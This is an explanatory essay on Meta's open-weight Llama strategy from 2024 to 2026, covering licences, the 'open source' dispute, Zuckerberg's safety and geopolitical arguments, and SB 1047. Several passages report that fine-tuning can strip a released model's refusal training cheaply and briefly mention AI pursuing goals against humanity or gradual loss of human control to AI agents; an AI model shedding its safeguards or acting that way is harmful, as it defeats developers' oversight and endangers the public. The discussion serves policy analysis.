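# Meta's case that American open-weight models must lead AI, from 2024 to 2026

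## Open-weight models and Meta's position before July 2024

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has let the public download several of its AI models since 2023. In 2024 its leaders argued that such models should become the standard most of the world's developers build on. They said this would make AI safer and spread its benefits, and that the standard had to be American. A year later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chief executive and controlling shareholder, said the company would be careful about what it opened, and it kept its next leading models private. He renewed the argument in a different form in August 2026, and in October Meta released a large downloadable model but kept a more advanced one private.

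Zuckerberg made much of the case himself. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, presented it to governments as Meta's president of global affairs. Joel Kaplan, a Republican who had worked in George W. Bush's White House, replaced him in early 2025. Yann LeCun, a New York University professor whom Zuckerberg recruited in 2013 to run a new research lab, was Meta's chief AI scientist and its most insistent advocate of open research. Alexandr Wang, founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, joined in June 2025 to lead Meta Superintelligence Labs, which built Meta's later models.

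Meta earns nearly all of its money from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so a free model of similar quality threatens their income in a way it does not threaten Meta's. Zuckerberg said in July 2024 that selling AI was not Meta's business model, as Sherin Shibu (2024) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*.

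### What a developer gives away with the weights

Meta's language models generate text by predicting the next word, adding it, and predicting again. Their predictions depend on their weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. The largest model in Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) had 65 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Anyone with the file of weights and a program to run it has the working model.

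An open-weight model has weights that people can download, run and modify. Its developer may still keep the training data and full training method secret, and may attach a licence that restricts use. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through the developer's products or a paid interface. When Meta began releasing Llama, the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, was closed. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) still described the newest capabilities of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as available only in closed, paid services.

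A downloader can run the model on private machines, so that the developer never sees the questions or the documents. This matters to a hospital with patient records. A downloader can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to suit it to a task or change its behaviour. Researchers at Yale and the Swiss university EPFL did this with Llama 2 to make Meditron, a medical model that Clegg, in *On AI, Progress and Vigilance Can Go Hand in Hand* (2024), held up as an example of what openness makes possible. Then there is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, often to get something small enough for a phone or a pair of glasses. (Distillation works on closed models too, since it needs only the outputs, but there the developer can watch for it and cut off the account.)

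The developer loses control to the same extent. A company that runs a closed model can log requests, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Safeguards are the hardest to maintain, because developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests largely by fine-tuning it, and more fine-tuning can undo that training. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this in *Mark Zuckerberg* (2024), Zuckerberg began his answer with "That's true." He expected most people to use the model unmodified, and some people acting in bad faith to "try to strip out all the bad stuff."

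After release, the developer's remaining control over a model is a contract. Under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms, and that person must then delete the model. But Meta cannot delete the copy remotely or see how it is used on a private machine. The policy attached to the licence gives an email address for reporting violations.

### The dispute over "open source"

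Meta has called Llama "open source" from the start. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected within days of Llama 2's release in July 2023. Its definition bars licences from discriminating against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. The Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* found that Llama 2's licence did both.

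The license discriminated against persons through a limit on user numbers. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 2 came out needed separate permission, which Meta could grant at its sole discretion. Zuckerberg later described this to Patel as a way to get a share of the revenue when a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon resold the model: "We just want them to come talk to us." But the clause also applied to companies of that size that only wanted to use Llama in their own products, including Meta's largest competitors.

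Meta's use policy prohibited military work, the operation of critical infrastructure, and anything to do with illegal drugs or controlled substances, along with plainly criminal uses. The Open Source Initiative replied that some of the prohibited fields could greatly benefit society, and that nobody can know in advance where a technology will be useful. It gave the example of Linux, the free operating system, whose core runs in medical devices and rockets because no licence prohibited those uses. It also objected to the rule that users obey the law, arguing that laws conflict between countries and some are unjust.

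The Llama 2 licence also restricted distillation. Users could not use the model or its outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives, so a developer could distil Llama 2 into a smaller Llama but not into a rival model.

Software licences never had to settle what counts as the "source" of a model. Programmers can read and change source code, but nobody can read 65 billion weights that way, and the weights do not reveal what went into the training. By November 2024, the Open Source Initiative had approved a separate definition for AI, as InfoQ (2024) reported. The definition requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without permission. It also requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.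 Llama fails this definition too, because Meta did not disclose its datasets. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Initiative considered the new definition unnecessary for ruling Llama out, since the Llama 3 licences still failed the old one and had added an exclusion of people in the European Union.

Clegg dismissed these objections. Sharon Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, reported that he compared the critics to people who insist that only vinyl is real music. He said only a handful of scientific and low-performing models would meet the strict definition, and added, "No one has copyright IP ownership over these two English words." He had a point about how few models qualified, but Google and Microsoft had already switched to "open weights", which describes Llama accurately and is just as easy to say. The distinction matters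 once a company proposes its model as a common standard, because Meta kept the right to refuse Llama to its largest users, which no one can do with Linux.

### From a restricted release to Llama 3

Meta did not initially plan to give everyone its best models. In November 2022 its researchers released Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, and took down the public demonstration after three days of ridicule over invented citations and advice on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta released the first Llama, in four sizes, on 24 February 2023 under far tighter conditions. Researchers had to apply for access, Meta decided case by case, and the licence excluded commercial use. Meta said in its announcement that the purpose was to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse."

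The restriction lasted about a week. On 3 March someone posted the model on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, and copies spread. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted it, with little success. "It felt a bit like Swiss cheese," Clegg told Goldman. In June two US senators complained in a letter to Zuckerberg that the model could be used for fraud, malware and harassment.

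The leak also showed Meta how many people wanted such a model. The company received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first Llama, and developers quickly built chatbots on it. Executives argued over the next release in weekly calls. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran the research lab, wanted it wide open, arguing that outside work would improve the model faster and more cheaply and help Meta catch up with rivals. Others asked how Meta would charge for a product it had given away, and what would happen if someone used it for a hacking spree. Zuckerberg decided to release it openly. LeCun told Goldman that Zuckerberg said, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

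Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and for most commercial use. Meta (2023) said in its announcement that openness was safer, because a generation of developers could stress-test the models and find faults that a single company would miss. The phrase "today's AI models" appears repeatedly in the announcement, and the qualification matters because the defence depended on the models being weak. Clegg made this explicit the day after the release, when he told BBC radio that the hype had run somewhat ahead of the technology and that warnings of catastrophe concerned models that did not yet exist. In January 2024 he described current systems as vast databases with "a gigantic autocomplete capacity", nowhere near the superintelligence of science fiction.

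That is a reasonable argument for releasing Llama 2, but it does not cover a model that is no longer weak, and Meta was trying hard to build one. On 18 April 2024 it released two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smaller was nearly as capable as the largest Llama 2 model, which had 70 billion. A third Llama 3 model, with 405 billion, was still in training, and Zuckerberg told Patel that he expected it to achieve leading results on a number of benchmarks.

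### Zuckerberg's conditions

Zuckerberg never promised that Meta would open all its models. In June 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Llama was far smaller than OpenAI's and Google's models, and that on balance he favoured openness for systems at that level. The Decoder summarised him as saying that this position would need rethinking for systems closer to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. He said Meta had not decided what it would do.

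By January 2024, Meta's ambition had grown and its stated reservation had become briefer. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that the company's long-term aim was to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly". In an interview with The Verge, quoted in Beebom's *Meta is Working to Achieve AGI*, he said Meta would "generally want to lean towards open source" for as long as that made sense and was "the safe and responsible thing to do."

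Zuckerberg was most specific about when Meta might withhold a model in an April interview with Patel, which appeared the day Llama 3 was released. "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do," he said. Meta would not release a model if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and the company felt "it's not responsible to open source it". He was optimistic that Meta could keep releasing its models for the foreseeable future.

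Patel asked what sort of change would count. Zuckerberg found that hard to answer in the abstract. He said any product can behave badly, and the question was "what things would we not be able to mitigate after it shows that." This is a sensible test for a service that Meta runs itself, because Meta can keep mitigating problems after launch. It works less well for open weights because, as Zuckerberg conceded in the same conversation, people can strip out the safeguards.

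In April 2024, Patel asked Zuckerberg about a model that someone has fine-tuned to explain why a smallpox sample failed to grow. Zuckerberg said he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company holding an AI far stronger than everyone else's, and thought the best protection was good open-source AI that became the standard. He drew on computer security, where an attacker with a weaker AI will succeed less often against a system that a stronger AI protects. He was less sure that this reasoning applied to bioweapons, saying, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that." He suggested keeping certain knowledge out of the training, and granted that a sufficiently bad actor, with no other AI to counter the threat, could be a risk.

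Patel also wanted Meta to write down in advance what would stop a release, as other labs had begun to do. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point on the existential risk side", then said that Meta was concentrating on fraud, violence and other everyday harms. He guessed that these would remain the practical problem for the next generation of models and perhaps the one after. He offered no written threshold, and the decision to release would rest on Meta's own judgement of each model, informed by what outside researchers had seen.

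Zuckerberg's second condition was that releasing a model had to benefit Meta. Patel asked whether Meta would still give away a model that cost $10 billion and was perfectly safe, and he replied, "As long as it's helping us then yeah." He cited the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published its server designs, as a precedent. Much of the industry adopted the designs, suppliers built for them in volume, and Meta saved billions of dollars. He said Meta could again save billions if outsiders found ways to run Llama 10 per cent more cheaply. He also wanted Meta never to depend on another company's closed model, after years of Apple telling it which features it could ship.

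He complained that investors did not understand this and saw openness as a pause between proprietary phases, much as people before the emperor Augustus had seen peace as the interval before the next attack. But he also described a case in which the investors would be right. He said Meta opens its infrastructure but keeps its products proprietary, so nobody can download the code for Instagram. "Maybe the model ends up being more of the product itself," he said, and then giving it away would be "a trickier economic calculation". As far as he could tell in April 2024, Meta was not in that position.

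## July 2024: Zuckerberg's argument that open models should become the standard

Meta released the 405-billion-parameter Llama on 23 July 2024, with improved versions of the two smaller models, and called the set Llama 3.1. Zuckerberg explained the policy the same day in an open letter, Meta's *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (2024). He left out the reservation he had made to Patel in April, that Meta might withhold a model whose abilities had changed in a worrying way. He argued that open models would become the industry standard, that this suited Meta, and that it would make the world safer. These claims need to be tested separately, because the release could have suited Meta without making anyone safer.

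### Linux, Unix and the forecast for 2025

Zuckerberg began with the history of operating systems. In numbered steps, his argument was:

1. Large technology companies once built their own closed versions of Unix, an operating system for powerful computers, and few people could picture such advanced software coming from anywhere else.
2. Linux, a free operating system whose code anyone could change, gained ground because it was cheap and adaptable. In time it also became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix, with more software built around it.
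3. AI is like operating systems in the ways that allowed Linux to win.
4. Open models are catching up. Llama 2 matched only an older generation of closed models, but Llama 3.1 405B is at the frontier.
5. So open models will become the standard, and from 2025 Llama models will be the most advanced in the industry.

The claim about the frontier was nearly right. Zuckerberg told the newsletter writer Rowan Cheung (2024), in *Exclusive interview with Mark Zuckerberg*, that the model was competitive with some of the leading closed models and ahead in some areas. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* ranked it slightly below the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but far above any earlier open-weight model. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reviewed Meta's own results, in which people comparing answers from two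 models clearly preferred OpenAI's GPT-4o to the new Llama but did not clearly prefer Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He concluded that "you can call it frontier if you squint", which could not have been said of Llama 2.

A small gap in July 2024 was still weak evidence that it would close. Linux caught up with Unix because programmers at many companies wrote improvements and the maintainers merged them into the next version. The licence helped, because anyone who distributes a modified Linux kernel has to make the modified source code available too.

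Llama had no equivalent. A hospital that fine-tuned it got a better medical model, but Meta's next model would not include the hospital's work unless Meta trained it in. Each generation needed a new training run. By Meta's count, the three Llama 3.1 models together took 39.3 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 4,500 years on a single chip. Very few organisations could attempt a run of that size, so outsiders mostly improved what surrounds a model, such as the programs that run it and the data for fine-tuning it. That work makes a model cheaper and more useful, but whether Llama became the most advanced model depended on Meta's own money and skill, so the history of Linux could not be used to predict it.

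Zuckerberg also used the forecast to sell developers on Llama. He told them that many people saw open models improving faster than closed ones and wanted to build on whatever would serve them best in the long run. A technology can become the standard partly because people expect it to. More immediately, he said, developers could run Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines for roughly half the cost of GPT-4o, keep their data private, and not worry that a supplier would change the model or cut them off. Meta had also relaxed its licence to let developers use Llama's outputs to improve other models, as long as the resulting model's name began with "Llama". Zuckerberg told Cheung that distillation and fine-tuning were the uses that excited him most.

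Mowshowitz gave Zuckerberg credit for admitting that he had wrongly expected open AI to win once before, but strongly predicted that he was wrong again. He also noticed that Zuckerberg was predicting both that open models would succeed and that one family, Meta's Llama, would become the base that everyone else adapted. Open models could catch up without Llama doing so, as a Chinese company showed in 2025.

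### What Meta stood to gain

Zuckerberg then turned to the question of why a company would give away something so expensive:

6. Meta needs the best technology for its products, and it must not depend on a competitor who can restrict what it builds.
7. If only Meta used Llama, nobody else would build tools for it or design chips to run it well, and it would fare no better than the closed versions of Unix.
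8. Competition in AI will stay close, so giving away any one model gives away little advantage.
9. Meta does not sell access to models, so releasing one costs it no revenue.
10. So openness is in Meta's interest, and developers can rely on it to last.

Meta's fear of dependence came from its experience with Apple. Meta reaches much of its audience through iPhones, where Apple decides which features an app may offer and takes a share of many payments. Zuckerberg told Cheung that it was "a little bit soul-crushing" to build a feature and then hear that a competitor would not allow it. Mowshowitz asked two chatbots what Apple had blocked, and their lists included tracking people across apps and taking payments without giving Apple a share. He concluded that Meta had mostly been trying to get around rules that Apple's customers wanted. Chatbots' answers are poor evidence, but Meta did have a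 public dispute with Apple over tracking.

Even if Apple's rules were good for users, Meta had a reason not to want another Apple, but it is less clear that AI was producing one. Apple controls the phone, and people rarely switch. In July 2024 at least three companies sold models of about the same quality, and a developer could move from one to another with modest work. Zuckerberg expected the competition to continue. Mowshowitz asked how Meta could both give Llama away safely, because others had models as good, and need Llama to avoid being trapped in someone else's system: "Which is it?" Both can be true, because a company that builds all its products around one closed model may find it hard to leave later, even if there are many good alternatives now. But the more alternatives there are, the weaker the case for spending billions to avoid being trapped.

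The claim about revenue is largely true, although Meta did hope for some income from the very large companies that needed separate permission. It shows that releasing a model is cheap once Meta has paid to train it, but not whether the training was worth the money. The claim also holds only while Meta does not sell access to its models, and Zuckerberg had told Patel in April that he could imagine the model becoming the product.

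Doubters suspected a simpler motive, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024). They thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a powerful free model. Hays (2024), in *The debate over open versus closed AI models is ‘ridiculous’*, reported in December 2024 that Llama's accessibility had helped Meta catch up after a slow start. Such a motive would not make the argument for openness wrong, but it would affect how long the openness lasted, because a company gains more from making its rivals' product free when it is behind than when it is ahead. Developers who downloaded Llama 3.1 could keep it whatever Meta decided later, but they depended on Meta for its successors as much as OpenAI's customers depended on OpenAI.

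### Access and the concentration of power

Zuckerberg's public-interest argument begins with access:

11. AI could do more for productivity, creativity and science than any other modern technology.
12. Startups, universities and many countries cannot afford to build leading models, but they can use and adapt a model that someone else has released.
13. So openness spreads the benefits, and it ensures that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies".

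Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, agreed with much of this. Speaking that week at the startup investor Y Combinator, she said open models give small firms a better chance of getting a product to customers, Understanding AI reported. In his interview with Cheung, Zuckerberg also said he expected a public backlash if only a few companies gained from AI and it did not "help lift all boats".

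The argument is strongest on who can use the models. Before July 2024, a university laboratory that wanted to alter a model of this quality or study its internals had to work for the company that owned it or get that company's permission. After that, the laboratory could download one, though it still needed serious equipment. At the usual two bytes per parameter, 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need eleven chips, or six if each parameter is stored in one byte with a small loss of precision. A company or university can rent that many by the hour from a cloud provider, but a household could not run the model at any useful speed.

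Meta alone decided what went into Llama, when the next version would appear, and on what terms. If the whole industry adopted Llama as its base, more firms would sell products, but they would all rely on one supplier, which Zuckerberg controls. A reader commenting below *Zuckerberg* (2024) on the Linux news site LWN found it "kinda funny" to hear Zuckerberg warn about power in the hands of a small number of companies. Another reader suggested spreading his fine words widely and holding him to them.

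Openness reduces the power of companies that sell access to models, but it may increase the power of the company whose free model becomes the standard. Khan was more careful than Zuckerberg. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, reported that she called openness "just one way to promote a level playing field" and acknowledged that open models also enable fraud and fake nude images.

### Can outsiders find the faults?

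Zuckerberg's safety argument divides harm in two, according to whether anyone meant it. He dealt with accidents first:

14. Some harm from AI is unintentional. A model may give bad health advice, or in more futuristic cases pursue a goal to humanity's detriment. Other harm is intentional, because someone uses a model to do it.
15. Unintentional harm covers most of what people fear from AI, including most catastrophic scenarios.
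16. Open systems are more transparent and many people can examine them, which is why open-source software has historically been more secure.
17. So open models should be significantly safer than closed ones against unintentional harm.

The argument is weakest in its inference from software to models. Someone who examines source code can find a faulty line, explain why it is dangerous and write a replacement for the maintainers to distribute, but nobody can find such a line in the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. An LWN reader made a better comparison, likening the weights to machine code, the form of a program that a computer runs, and the training data to source code. Meta had published the weights but not the training data, so by this comparison it had released a program without its source code.

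Some of the benefit does carry over. Anyone can test a closed model by asking it questions, within the limits its owner sets. A researcher who has the weights can also record the activity inside the model as it answers, change parts of the model to see what happens, or use the weights to calculate prompts that defeat its safeguards. The results also stay reproducible, because the owner cannot change a downloaded copy. So outsiders are likely to find more faults in an open model than in a closed one of the same quality.

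Zuckerberg compared open and closed models on finding faults but left out fixing them, which is harder with open models. An outsider can fine-tune a copy to stop giving a particular piece of bad medical advice, but this may leave the underlying fault in place and doesn't change anyone else's copy. If the fault comes from the original training, only Meta can correct it thoroughly, and only in a new release that users are free to ignore. A closed provider can replace its model for every customer in an afternoon.

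Mowshowitz also objected that users of Linux and users of more capable AI have different incentives. A company that runs Linux wants it to be secure because an insecure system mostly harms the company itself, so what is safe for the user is safe for everyone else. The company can also repair the damage and try again. With more capable AI, he argued, a user may want a model that takes risks at other people's expense, and there may be no second chance after a serious failure. The objection is weak for bad health advice, which users and developers both want to avoid, but strong for the catastrophes that Zuckerberg put in the same category.

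Mowshowitz also complained that Zuckerberg never mentioned catastrophic risk. This was slightly unfair, because the letter does refer to "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios", and Zuckerberg offered outside scrutiny as the protection against them too. But scrutiny of a released model protects people only if someone notices the danger before it does damage, and even then nobody can recall the copies.

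Mowshowitz's better point was that some harms are neither accidents nor crimes. Suppose companies hand more and more decisions to AI agents because their competitors are doing so, until people lose control they meant to keep. Each company acted on purpose, but none wanted the result, so Zuckerberg's definition counts it as unintentional harm. Having many people inspect the model would not prevent it, because the model may be working as designed.

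### Is a web search the right comparison?

For intentional harm Zuckerberg had a different argument, and he started with the models of 2024:

18. Models learn from information that is already on the internet.
19. So the question is whether a model enables more harm than a person could do with what a search engine quickly finds.
20. Meta tests its models for dangerous abilities and aims to reduce the risks before release, and others can run their own tests.

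Comparing a model with a search engine is a way to measure marginal risk, the harm that a released model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. This is the right measure, because Llama shouldn't be blamed for providing instructions that are already widely available.

A fixed comparison also helps prevent small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed, as they could if Meta compared each new model only with the one before. In an invented example, each release makes some attack 20 per cent easier than the last one did, and Meta considers 20 per cent acceptable. Every release passes, but after ten releases the attack is about six times as easy as at the start (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). Comparing each model with web search would have revealed this, provided that the tester kept using the web search of 2024.

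A search engine returns pages, but the person still has to understand them, combine them, and work out what went wrong when the first attempt fails. A model can help with all of that, so two tools that draw on the same public information may differ greatly in the harm they enable. Zuckerberg partly conceded this when he wrote that individuals might one day use models to create entirely new harms from information on the internet.

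Readers of LWN argued over the same step. One wrote that sufficiently powerful AI should not be open, because nobody wants open toolkits for nuclear or biological weapons. Another answered that the science of such weapons is already widely known, and that the hard part is producing the components reliably at scale. If that is right, a model that only explains the science adds little, and tests should measure how much a model can teach someone about the practical work.

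Meta reported that in its tests Llama 3.1 gave no significant help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz accepted the conclusion but not the method. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards, so he thought the testers should have used a version without them, ideally one fine-tuned for the dangerous task. Some of the results were also hard to interpret. In simulated attempts to trick people with tailored emails, an AI judge scored the 70-billion-parameter model as successful 24 per cent of the time and the much larger one only 14 per cent. Mowshowitz wondered whether this was because the smaller model had been the judge.

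He nonetheless put the chance that the release was safe enough at over 99 per cent, because models of about GPT-4's ability had been in use for more than a year without disaster. He worried that Meta's tests might miss a real danger in a later model, whose release would be irreversible. In the same post he contrasted Zuckerberg's reaction with that of the researcher Andrew Critch, who had welcomed the release but warned that openly releasing a frontier model would soon be irresponsible. The disagreement was therefore about what rule should apply to later models, and Zuckerberg had not proposed one.

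He also did not mention how easily users can undo Meta's precautions, as Transformer pointed out that week. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous uses of AI, said that his colleagues could strip the safeguards from Llama 3 70B in minutes for 50 cents. Joshua Saxe, who worked on security at Meta, replied that the company had published its security tests, a paper describing the results, and three tools for filtering the model's inputs and outputs. His reply did not address Ladish's point, because someone who removes the safeguards will not install the filters.

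Another participant in that exchange, which Mowshowitz reproduced, asked whether releasing models had yet caused any meaningful harm. Ladish said that most of the attacks he had seen used GPT-4, since attackers usually want the best model available. He thought Llama 3.1 405B might be the first open model they preferred. OpenAI was also about to let customers fine-tune GPT-4o, but Ladish thought the biggest difference was that OpenAI could shut down an obviously malicious version, while Meta could not do the same with Llama.

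### Can larger institutions check smaller attackers?

Zuckerberg's answer for the more dangerous models of the future was about the balance of power:

21. Once individuals can use AI to create new harms, safety will depend on whether someone stronger can stop them.
22. Meta already protects its social networks this way, by using AI systems that are more robust than those of the people attacking them.
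23. If everyone has models of a similar generation, which openness promotes, then governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors with less.
24. So a world in which AI is widely deployed is safer than one in which it is not.

The example of Meta's networks works against the conclusion. Mowshowitz observed that Meta beats spammers because it has better tools than they do. If Meta published its best tools, its only remaining advantage would be greater computing power. Mowshowitz found no argument in the letter that this alone would be enough to beat spammers.

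Large institutions have more computing power whether models are open or closed. Openness changes who has a good model. Attackers get one, but so do defenders who would otherwise lack one, such as a small software firm or the volunteers who maintain a widely used program. Zuckerberg's argument would have been better if he had written about these small defenders instead of governments and large institutions, which could buy access to closed models anyway.

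Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, objected that defence has to succeed every time. "Offense needs only to get lucky once," he told Time. Suppose, for illustration, that an organisation runs 100 systems and that each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being patched. The chance that at least one stays unpatched is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. To reduce that to 1 per cent, the organisation could miss only about one system in 10,000, instead of one in 100.

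More computing power helps a defender only if it reduces those misses, which it often can. A defender with a good model can search its own code for faults and fix them before anyone attacks, and no attacker, however intelligent, can exploit a fault that no longer exists. The 63 per cent figure also assumes that the systems fail independently. If one automatic update patches all 100 systems or none of them, the probability of a gap is 1 per cent. And one gap need not be fatal. If an intruder has to get through three separate layers of defence, each of which fails one time in a hundred, the chance of a clear way into a given system is one in a million, and across 100 systems it is about one in 10,000. So the arithmetic shows only that having more computers than the attacker is not enough. The result depends on how quickly defenders can repair things and how much damage a single failure does.

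Both of those favour defenders much more in computer security than in biology. A software company can release a fix within hours of finding a flaw. Miotti told Time that an outbreak can kill people within days, whereas getting a treatment to patients may take years, and a government cannot shorten a clinical trial much by buying more chips. Zuckerberg had voiced a similar doubt to Patel in April, but he did not mention it in July.

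Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, objected in comments to Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent", and said that the most authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power. Chaudhry, who comes from Pakistan, added that cyberattacks and disinformation are a much greater danger in countries with young institutions and little money. The government of such a country may lack the advantage in computing power that Zuckerberg's argument requires, and its citizens may need protection from the government itself. Zuckerberg discussed hostile states separately, but he considered only whether closed models would keep the technology from China.

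Meta said little more about safety that year. In December Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president working on generative AI, told a conference that progress would come only "if we go the open route". When asked about the technology falling into the wrong hands, he talked about the benefits of openness, according to Hays.

### The California bill

The argument had an immediate political use. California's legislature was considering SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on the safety of very large models, and in Washington the proposed ENFORCE Act could also have restricted open releases. Time called Zuckerberg's letter a deft political move and reported that many of the investors and executives who praised it had been campaigning against such laws.

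SB 1047 would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. Llama 3.1 405B had taken 3.8 × 10^25, less than half the threshold, but the bill probably would have covered its successor. According to Understanding AI, a developer would have needed a written safety policy that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued violators for up to 10 per cent of the cost of training the model, plus punitive damages.

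The bill did not ban open weights, and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down covered only the copies they controlled. But the assurance it required also extended to versions that other people had fine-tuned. Meta had no control over those, so it might have been able to comply only by not releasing the model. "My goal is not to shut down open source," Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, spoke after him and said he would have a hard time knowing what the law required of him.

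Mowshowitz thought the bill was right to put that burden on developers. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," he told Understanding AI. The journalist who interviewed him compared models to trucks, which people use for many useful things but can also fill with fertiliser and diesel fuel to make a bomb. The journalist argued that a manufacturer could not sell trucks if it had to certify that none would ever be used that way. He also argued that a model's defensive uses might far outweigh its harmful ones, and that it was unclear whether a court would let Meta set the benefits against the harm.

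The comparison is a good argument against holding a developer responsible for every crime that someone commits with its product, but a weaker argument that release is safe. People know roughly what a truck bomb can do, and governments can control the explosives. But a developer may not know what a new model can do until after releasing it, which is the situation the bill's supporters had in mind.

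Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* proposed instead that developers be held responsible only for known harms native to the model, and that the law otherwise regulate the systems that use models. This approach works for a bank or a hospital, which an inspector can visit. It does much less about the case in dispute, a person who strips the safeguards from a model at home.

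Organisations with different interests opposed the bill. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which all work on open software or open models, wrote to Wiener on 8 August that they supported responsible development but that the bill needed considerable improvement to avoid harming the open-source community. Anthropic, which sells a closed model, also opposed the version then under discussion, Transformer reported. It wanted the law to penalise companies for bad outcomes, with less enforcement before any harm occurred. OpenAI announced its opposition in August. Two of the leading closed companies therefore opposed the bill, as Meta did, at least for a time, although Zuckerberg had suggested in July that such companies lobby against open models to protect their sales.

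Californian voters were more favourable. Transformer cited a poll in which 59 per cent supported the bill and 20 per cent opposed it. The writer Jonathan Taplin warned in The Hill that its defeat would let technology companies "keep the winnings" and leave everyone else to pay for the damage they caused. The legislature passed the bill on 29 August, according to Mozilla (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, leaving Meta to decide what to release.

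## 2024: the argument that the open standard must be American

While California debated SB 1047, the federal government was considering whether to control model weights. Meta's case in Washington was largely about China. Meta argued that developers around the world would end up building on somebody's open models, and that the United States should make sure those models were American. It made this case to officials in March 2024. Zuckerberg repeated it briefly in his July letter, and Clegg made it at greater length in November, when he opened Llama to American defence and security agencies.

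### Meta's advice to the Commerce Department

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's internet policy agency, asked for public comments and received 332, according to its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

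In a submission of nearly fifty pages, Meta wrote that the United States could "embed our innovation and values in the fabric of the AI revolution" by having developers abroad build on American technology. It argued that if Washington restricted American releases, other countries would supply models instead, and that those models might be censored or subject to unfriendly governments.

Meta cited Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, as a precedent. American rules about dealing with Huawei had left some American companies unsure whether they could help write 5G standards alongside it. Meta said this had helped Huawei dominate the market until the US government clarified the rules. Meta also cited past export controls on encryption in web browsers, which the government eventually rolled back.

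Meta included reservations that Zuckerberg had left out in July. It said that not every model should be open, and that it had withheld the weights of Audiobox, an audio generator that people could use to imitate voices. It added that publishing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all", since training could soon cost more than $1 billion. So Meta was asking Washington to treat open American models as a national interest while reserving the right not to release any.

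### Would China steal closed models anyway?

Some people wanted American companies to close their models so that China could not get them. In his July letter, Zuckerberg replied that this "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies". He wrote that America's adversaries are great at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are far from making theft difficult. Llama 3.1 405B is 810 gigabytes, which does fit on a one-terabyte thumb drive that anyone can buy. He thought a world of closed models would most likely leave the best ones with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while startups and universities missed out.

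Meta had given NTIA some evidence for this, citing leaks from AI companies and the March 2024 arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. The arrest shows that insiders are a real danger, although trade secrets are not the same as the weights of a frontier model.

Developers can also get around a closed model by distilling it, which means training their own model on its outputs. *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, a Just Security article also posted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2024), noted that the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen model was still identifying itself to users as Anthropic's Claude. But a distilled model is an imitation, and developers can make it only after the original is on sale.

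The threat of theft can weaken the case for keeping a model's weights closed without eliminating it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American company has a model that Chinese developers would need six months to match, and that there is a 50 per cent chance that spies copy the weights on the day training ends. If the company publishes the weights that day, its lead over China in access to such a model is zero. If it keeps them closed, the lead is zero if they are stolen and six months if they are not, so the expected lead is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3 months.

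With a 90 per cent chance of immediate theft, keeping the model closed preserves only 0.6 months of the lead, or about 18 days. If theft is certain but takes the spies four months, it preserves four months. The benefit disappears only if theft is certain and immediate, which is more than Zuckerberg claimed.

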